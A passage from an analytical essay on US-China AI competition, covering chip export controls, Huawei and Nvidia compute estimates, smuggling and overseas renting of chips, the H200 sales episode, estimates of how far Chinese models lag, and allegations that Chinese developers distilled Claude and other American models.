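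The hotline is evidence against the strongest claim on each side. China agreed to it despite the chip controls, so containment does not rule out cooperation. China also agreed when the American lead was, by Anthropic's own estimate, at least several months, so a commanding lead was not necessary either. The record doesn't show whether Beijing would have agreed to more if the controls had been looser. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that trust remains low on both sides, and that Chinese state media accuse America of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. McGuire argues instead that only maximum pressure through export controls will change Beijing's mind.

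Research on bargaining suggests that a very large lead could make a deal harder. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, modelled a contest in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A country that is nearly level probably has too good a chance of winning to give up, while one that is far behind may be unable to threaten to start racing again. The leader keeps its promises because of that threat.

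This conflicts with Anthropic's belief that talks go best when America has a large advantage. A hotline doesn't reduce either side's capability, so each can agree to it without getting anything else in return, but Beijing would want something in exchange for slowing down. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader offers technology, and Amodei has not said what America should offer in place of chips.

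## Whether chips are what holds China back

Anthropic thinks chips are the main thing China's AI developers lack, so Amodei does not want to offer any to Beijing. If Anthropic is wrong, tighter controls would cost American chipmakers a big market and gain the US very little.

### How analysts count compute

A country's total compute is the number of chips it has multiplied by the performance of each chip. Because performance varies so much, analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, so a million of them equal roughly 500,000 H100s.

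This measure leaves out how fast a chip's memory can supply it with data, which matters a lot for inference. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 but, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, may be the better chip for inference. The measure also leaves out software, and because Huawei's is much less mature than Nvidia's, it probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

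### Why China makes so few AI chips

An AI chip has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, packaged beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. China has trouble making both the dies and the memory.

The most advanced machines for printing logic chips use extreme ultraviolet light, and the US and its allies do not let China buy them. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI, an AI research group, reported in September 2026 that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

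Huawei could use bigger dies to make up for fewer transistors per square millimetre, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Yield, the share of dies that work, falls exponentially as the area grows. Epoch gives an example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, an 800-square-millimetre AI die would have a yield of 12%. This is probably why Huawei shrank the dies in its AI chips this year, from about 665 square millimetres to about 400.

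Even so, SMIC can probably make more logic dies than Huawei can use. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Memory is currently the tighter limit. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) also identifies lithography equipment and memory as the hard bottlenecks.

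### Huawei compared with Nvidia

Epoch estimated Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
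| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Huawei's chips add up to 1.5 million, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, each worth almost four H100s on average, for a total of 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the performance, so their total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, that share could be as high as 6%.

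Huawei's position looks worse if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Its output could then stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch also considered an implausibly generous case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, and its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei does somewhat better when output is measured by memory bandwidth instead of calculations, reaching 3.2% of Nvidia's total in 2028 with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

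Anthropic's figures for Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations study by McGuire. They are from the more generous to Huawei of his two scenarios, in which the company makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his central scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips in each of those years, which would give it under 3% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

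The generous scenario was also more realistic than McGuire expected. Epoch now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice as many as in his central scenario, and its estimate for 2026 is halfway between the central and generous scenarios. McGuire underestimated how much Huawei could do with stockpiled parts. But he was right about the size of the gap, because even 800,000 chips is a small number compared with Nvidia's output.

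Comparing the two companies leaves out other chip designers in both countries. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei accounts for a little over three quarters of the compute from Chinese-designed chips, and Alibaba, Cambricon and others supply the rest. In the United States, Google and Amazon also design AI chips. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make 1 to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States that year.

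### What China gets from elsewhere

If Chinese developers had only Chinese chips, they would be much further behind in compute than they are. ChinaTalk added up everything they could use, including chips in other countries:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
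| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk study worked backwards from the compute that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement gives the figure some support, but the ranges are wide, and ChinaTalk claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

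On these figures, smuggling and renting provide about half of China's compute, which supports Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers depend heavily on the two routes it wants to close. New rules would affect the two routes differently. A Chinese company that loses its contract with a data centre in Malaysia loses the compute at once, but chips already smuggled into China would keep working even if smuggling stopped.

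Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it collected indictments and news reports about chips that had gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers. These came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each was likely to sell.

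The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion, that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with 25% as the middle estimate. At the high end of Epoch's smuggling estimates, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute by the end of 2025.

The Super Micro case accounts for about half of the diverted or missing compute that Epoch counted. Prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed them on to China. Epoch put the servers at roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, but it adds that most of the servers the front company ordered went there. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents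 on news of this case alone.

Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though a mismatch in customs records does not show what the shipments contained.

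Renting is probably the largest source and the hardest to measure. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant data centres for large training runs, because of delays in sending data. But Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. Tencent's complaints about American restrictions on renting also suggest that these data centres matter for training.

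### How large the American lead is

Epoch estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the shares at 75% and 15% in 2024. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's compute at 14%, higher than Epoch's figure partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

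Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how the difference in chips affects a single site. It has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch estimates that this is 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so Horinger uses 18% as much power for 7% as much compute. China's abundant electricity can make up for some of this inefficiency, but Epoch expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, even with twice the power.

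Anthropic also wrote in May, citing "one study", that the US would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it first strengthened its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute. Anthropic did not name the study in the text, give a date for the forecast, or explain whether the figure covered a year's production or every chip in use.

Estimates of the US chip lead over China depend heavily on what is counted. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted chips without adjusting for performance and found that the US would have about three times as many as China at the end of 2025. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* put the US lead in total compute at roughly ten to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counted only chips made in 2026 and estimated that they would give the US 21 to 49 times as much compute as China if no American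 chips were sold or smuggled there.

Eleven to one is therefore plausible, and not an especially high estimate. But it is a forecast that assumes a policy Washington had not adopted, not a measurement of the lead in May 2026.

### Whether money is also a constraint

Chan told Congress that limited capital, as well as export controls, held Chinese developers back. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025 alone. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

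McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend so little mainly because they cannot buy enough chips. That is probably part of the reason, since a data centre is of little use without chips. But money would soon become a problem if the controls were lifted. At $25,000 each, the manufacturer's price for an H100 in some of Epoch's smuggling cases, three million chips would cost $75 billion, well over Alibaba's planned AI spending for three years. Anthropic mentions China's lack of revenue and capital, but gives it much less attention than chips.

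Lifting the chip controls would therefore help Chinese developers a lot, but they would still be behind American ones. The largest companies, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, would gain the most because they could afford to buy chips in bulk.

### The argument over selling chips

Some American analysts accept that China is short of chips and still think the US should sell it more. They worry that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted". It also pointed out that Nvidia had newer chips than the H200, so China would get good American chips but not the best. On this view, sales would keep Chinese developers using American technology and bring in revenue for American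 companies.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said of China, "We're very, very close". If so, the export controls would have little advantage left to protect. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware has improved a lot, but that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips. The production figures also appear to conflict with Huang's remark.

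Opponents of chip sales, including Anthropic, reply that China will try to replace American chips whatever Washington does. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) ridicules the idea of telling China that you are selling it chips to keep it dependent, since its leaders will obviously refuse. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu says she thinks Beijing buys American technology to learn from it and build its own later. She thinks imposing controls and then relaxing them is the worst combination, because China speeds up its own efforts and learns that America will back down.

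The controls have probably pushed China somewhat towards self-reliance. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market this year. As more developers use Huawei's chips, they find problems that Huawei can fix, which should gradually improve its software. Epoch thinks this could become a self-reinforcing cycle, though it has barely begun. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

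More recent efforts have gone better. Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Chinese chips can evidently support good models, but there are too few of them, and even a 90% share of a market short of chips doesn't provide much compute.

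So the important question is how long China will take to make enough chips of its own. Epoch thinks China is unlikely to catch up by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12 to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic to fit in more transistors without better lithography machines. Its AI chips are not due to use this method until 2030, and stacking is much harder with large, hot AI chips than with phone chips.

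This is why the Brookings essay's case, like Anthropic's, depends on when very powerful AI will arrive. If such AI is far off, the controls mostly give up a large market while China builds its own industry. The essay, published in February, argued that AI progress had plateaued and that Trump was therefore probably right to loosen the controls.

That judgement now looks wrong, because Anthropic released Mythos Preview two months later and models have continued to improve quickly. The essay's conditional reasoning still seems sound, but it now supports tight controls, at least for the next few years.

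Revenue is a weaker argument for selling chips to China. McGuire notes that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand in late 2025, and the H200 uses a type of high-bandwidth memory that is scarce everywhere. While supply is this tight, Nvidia can sell much of what China would have bought to other customers. Losing Chinese customers would reduce its revenue more if American spending on data centres fell.

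AI Frontiers proposed a middle position in which Washington would allow chip sales but control their number to manage America's overall advantage in compute, because many older chips can matter as much as a few of the newest. This would at least give the policy a target. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the US has not decided what it wants the controls to achieve or how to judge whether they have worked.

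### What happened to the H200

Trump's decision to allow H200 sales should have been a good test of these arguments. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best American AI chip that China could buy, and Huawei does not plan to make anything better until the end of 2027. But a year after Trump announced the decision, we had learned more about Beijing's priorities than about what the chips would do for Chinese AI.

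Under the January rule, Nvidia may export to China at most half as many of the chips as it sells to American customers. It must also check who its buyers are, to keep the chips away from the military. Tom's Hardware reported in *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* that the US would approve only selected Chinese customers.

Beijing then imposed its own conditions. By late February it had approved some imports, according to the Brookings essay, but no chips had been delivered because American security reviews were continuing and China had not finished its import rules. In August TrendForce checked with suppliers and found it "highly uncertain" whether H200s would enter China.

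An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the roughly 600,000 H200s that Beijing kept out of the mainland would provide about two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. It is striking that the Chinese government kept that much from its own developers.

McGuire thought China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to make Washington offer better chips, and Washington did then offer the H200. But if Beijing were only bargaining, it would probably have let in more H200s by now, because its developers are so short of chips. It probably also wants to guarantee Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a market, as Asia Times expected.

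Beijing's refusal to let in American chips weakens the case for selling them, because the US cannot keep China dependent on chips it won't import. It also weakens the case against, because the sales have not given Chinese developers the huge boost that opponents feared, although this may change if Beijing relents.

Estimates of that boost vary with the number of chips and the baseline. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could otherwise produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. He wrote before the January rule, which would allow far fewer. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the rule's limit at about 890,000 chips and estimates that this many would raise China's total processing power by over 250% compared with its projected level for 2026.

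The 250% figure implies that China would otherwise have only about 350,000 H100-equivalents, far fewer than Epoch thinks Huawei alone will make this year. An extra 890,000 H200s would roughly double the new supply, based on Epoch's figure for Huawei, and add about a third to the compute China can already use, based on ChinaTalk's estimate. Those are still large increases, especially if a few developers got most of the chips. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2 had in March 2026.

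IFP estimates that if the US sold H200s to China without restriction, its advantage in compute made in 2026 would shrink from at least 21:1 to between 6.7:1 and 1.2:1, depending on Chinese demand and on how developers use Nvidia's newer chips.

### Whether more chips also lead to better algorithms

Anthropic believes a lead in compute also produces a lead in algorithms, because researchers with more chips can run more experiments. If that is right, counting chips alone understates America's advantage.

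Part of the claim is easy to accept, because better software gets more output from each chip. Epoch cites a test in which the same rack of Nvidia chips produced almost five times as much text with one program for running models as with another.

It is less clear how much faster researchers make discoveries when they have more chips, and Anthropic's paper does not measure this. Ten times as many experiments will probably not yield ten times as many good ideas, since researchers run the most promising experiments first and somebody has to interpret the results. Extra chips should help more as AI systems take over more of the research. Lin Junyang complained that his team at Alibaba had little compute to spare, which suggests that scarcity keeps Chinese developers from running some experiments.

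The advantage also lasts only as long as the discoveries stay secret. Once researchers publish a method or an engineer takes it to another company, anyone with enough chips can use it. American developers can learn from Chinese ones in the same way, since Chinese companies publish a lot about how their open models work. Washington has good reason to concentrate on compute, which is much harder to copy than an idea, but an American lead in algorithms may keep shrinking as methods spread.

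This matters for the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for because effective training compute grows roughly 17-fold a year. That figure comes from multiplying Amodei's estimate that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given ability by a factor of about four each year by McGuire's figure of 4.2-fold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs.

If Chinese developers had equally good algorithms, and their compute grew as fast as America's but stayed 11 times smaller, they would match today's best American model in about ten months (log 11 / log 17 years). At the present ratio of about seven to one, they would take about eight months, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that America is "at least several months" ahead.

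America would need about 17 times as much compute as China to get a 12-month lead from compute alone, and nearly 300 times as much to get a 24-month lead. With 11 times as much compute, American developers could also reach a 12-month lead if their algorithms were about four months ahead of China's. To reach 24 months with the same compute advantage, their algorithms would have to be more than two years ahead.

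This is only an illustration. It assumes that each country trains models with a fixed share of its chips, but a Chinese company could concentrate its compute on one large run. It also assumes that both countries' compute grows at the same rate. If strict controls slowed the growth of China's compute, the American lead would lengthen every year without any American advantage in algorithms, and Epoch's forecasts for Huawei suggest that this could happen. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore achievable if the controls work. The upper end would require China's compute to fall much further behind, or American developers to keep their best methods secret for years.

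## How close Chinese models are, and what distillation explains

A country with a seventh of America's compute and equally good methods would trail America by about eight months. Published estimates of how far Chinese models trailed in 2026 range from about two to eight months. Anthropic says the gap is this small partly because Chinese developers distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. It expects a crackdown on distillation to help widen the gap to a year or two. Whether that is realistic depends on what the estimates measure and how much a developer can gain from distillation.

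### How analysts measure the lag

Analysts measure a capability lag by giving American and Chinese models the same tests, combining each model's results into one score, and finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. Measuring just after a big Chinese release therefore gives a smaller number than measuring just before.

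The count also depends on the starting date. Raschka counted from the day the weights became public, but Moonshot had released the model on 23 October, and counting from then gives 52 days.

All such measurements describe the past. On 3 December, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, and nobody yet knew how long an open-weight model would take to match it.

### CAISI's estimate of eight months

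CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May, two weeks before Anthropic's paper. It concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving any task.

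V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The gap varied greatly between tests:

| Area | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
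|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | Three competitions | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 in science and slightly ahead of it in mathematics. Most of its deficit came from the top three rows. CAISI weighted the five areas equally but used only one test each for cyber security and abstract reasoning, so those two tests made up 40% of the score. CAISI also had to estimate V4 Pro's cyber result from a subset of the tasks. Another equally reasonable choice of tests could have produced a noticeably shorter lag.

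On the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. So V4 Pro was either two or eight months behind, depending on who chose the tests.

CAISI's figure is probably the better guide. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public, which makes them hard for developers to train for but also means outsiders can't check them. The tests on which V4 Pro kept up include several where every leading model scores over 90%, so they can't show much of a difference. CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

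### Why other estimates are smaller

Mozilla's September report on open-source AI put the best open models about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI estimated four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take a person. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but Epoch's estimate was almost the same.

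Some of the difference from CAISI's eight-month figure is probably real progress. Mozilla's data ran to 1 September, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3 and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that both models could do much of the coding work behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

Cloutier and colleagues also found that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company jumps ahead with a breakthrough, such as models that reason step by step, and then others work out what it did and catch up. The researchers divided the history of language models into three eras and tested each era's models on the benchmarks of the time, because a benchmark stops being informative once most models do well on it. In each new era, open models matched the first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. Anthropic hopes for a lead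 of one to two years, which would go against this trend if it continues.

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3% and called it the lowest on record. The Index's figure is lower, which suggests that the two were measuring different things.

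These percentages are hard to interpret because leaderboards usually score models by how often they beat one another, and the zero point on such a scale is arbitrary. CAISI's scale has the same problem. V4 Pro's score is 37% below GPT-5.5's, but if CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would be 20% and the models' predicted results would stay the same. A gap of 2.7% could therefore be large or small.

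The highest recent figure, nine months, comes from DeepSeek's researchers. In October they put their lag at roughly three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A day after that article, Ahmed (2026) put "up to nine months" in the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The nine-month figure is a forecast of what a crackdown might do, so it doesn't contradict the lower measurements.

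The estimates also compare different groups of models:

| Estimate | Models behind | Models ahead | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | Best released American models | About 8 months |
| Mozilla, September | Best open models from any country | Best closed models | 4.4 months |
| DeepSeek researchers, October | DeepSeek's own | Top American models | 3–6 months |
| Raschka, 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Best released closed models | 64 days |
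| Raschka, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Best released closed models | 93 days |

Most of these figures cover only Chinese models that anyone can download. If Anthropic is right that Chinese developers now keep their best models closed, comparing only open models makes China look further behind than it is. The best open models are mostly Chinese, but other countries release them too. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

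Comparisons of publicly available models may understate the American lead because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached a given score earlier with a private model. Mythos Preview, for example, would not count in such a comparison. Released models are the right ones to compare for the sale of AI services, but hacking and AI research depend more on what a developer and its government can use privately, and there the American lead could be months longer than any of these figures.

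### How much ability a lag represents

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, but a month of lag does not always represent the same difference in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, makes this easier to see. Epoch found that the best score on it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate:

- A lag of 8 months is 14 × 8/12, or about 9 points.
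- A lag of 12 months is 14 points.
- A lag of 24 months is 28 points.

If progress doubled to 28 points a year, an eight-month lag would be about 19 points. If Chinese models instead stayed 9 points behind while both countries sped up to that rate, the lag would fall to four months even though the gap in ability was the same. Since AI progress has been speeding up, a shorter lag in months is weaker evidence of catching up than it seems.

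*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Washington think tank SCSP, uses the index to track the gap. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, then grew to 9 by that November. This summer Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 158. At 14 points a year, that 5-point gap is about four months. At the same rate, the top of Anthropic's range would be a slightly bigger gap than the one in September 2023, before Chinese developers closed most of it.

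### How distillation works

In its original, technical sense, distillation means training a small model to reproduce all the probabilities a large one assigns to possible next words. Someone who only uses a closed model through the internet sees the words it chose and not the probabilities. What Chinese developers do with Claude is therefore a looser form of distillation, which many researchers would call training on synthetic data. It usually goes like this:

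1. The developer writes a large number of prompts that exercise a skill it wants, such as fixing errors in a program.
2. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them.
3. The developer discards bad answers and puts the rest into a consistent format.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers word by word.
5. The student then practises on tasks with checkable answers and gets a reward when it succeeds. This is reinforcement learning, and the student has to produce the attempts itself.

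A teacher can also mark a student's work or invent tasks for it to practise on. Sometimes the teacher's contribution is so indirect that it is hard to say whether the final model was distilled from it. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the American research institute Ai2, describes a developer who uses GPT to produce examples for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer then uses the small model to prepare a huge amount of text and trains a new model on it from scratch.

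Distillation is common and often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Lambert writes that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, which is allowed. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that American developers can lawfully learn from a Chinese open model but may not do the same with GPT or Claude.

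Companies that sell closed models generally forbid customers from using them to build competing models, but have seldom enforced this. Elon Musk said in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

MiniMax was responsible for most of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to fraudulent accounts in February, and the numbers that Anthropic has alleged since then are much larger:

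| Date of allegation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai together | Nearly 200 million |

The September total probably includes the Moonshot figure above it.

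Anthropic said that all three developers it named in February wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding or using tools. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

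OpenAI later told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Santage (2026), in *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models*). In November Moonshot reportedly began to distil Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

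The companies have said little in reply. None of the three accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Moonshot did not immediately answer questions about the November report. The fullest response so far is the commerce ministry's rejection of the US government's accusations in September.

Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for complaining that others trained on Claude's outputs when it had trained its own models on other people's writing without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

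The comparison is fair, and it also shows what a defensible complaint about distillation would be. The judge in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. So Anthropic was at fault for how it got the books. By the same reasoning, the objection to the Chinese developers should be that they used fraudulent accounts, not that they learned from Claude's answers. Anthropic draws roughly this distinction itself when it calls distillation "legitimate" in general and "illicit" in these cases.

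Lambert also wants lawmakers to distinguish legitimate distillation from abuse. He accepts that some Chinese developers are abusing access to American models and that the US should stop them, but he calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" because it could make an ordinary research technique sound criminal. He fears that broad rules would deter American companies and universities from using Chinese open-weight models, which many of them depend on. Replacing those models would take at least six months, and by then many researchers would have moved to closed systems or other subjects. He expects Chinese companies to keep distilling regardless of American law. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI.

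### How much of the closeness distillation explains

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Lambert disagreed the same month in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He wrote that he would not call distillation a crucial factor, and that its effect on how far Chinese models lag would be hard to measure.

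He first estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax got 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. His own team had used about 20 billion tokens to teach Olmo 3 to follow instructions, and he thought a set ten times as big would be reasonable. So the two companies had enough to make a real difference to the later stages of training, while DeepSeek, with 150,000 exchanges, had barely enough for an experiment.

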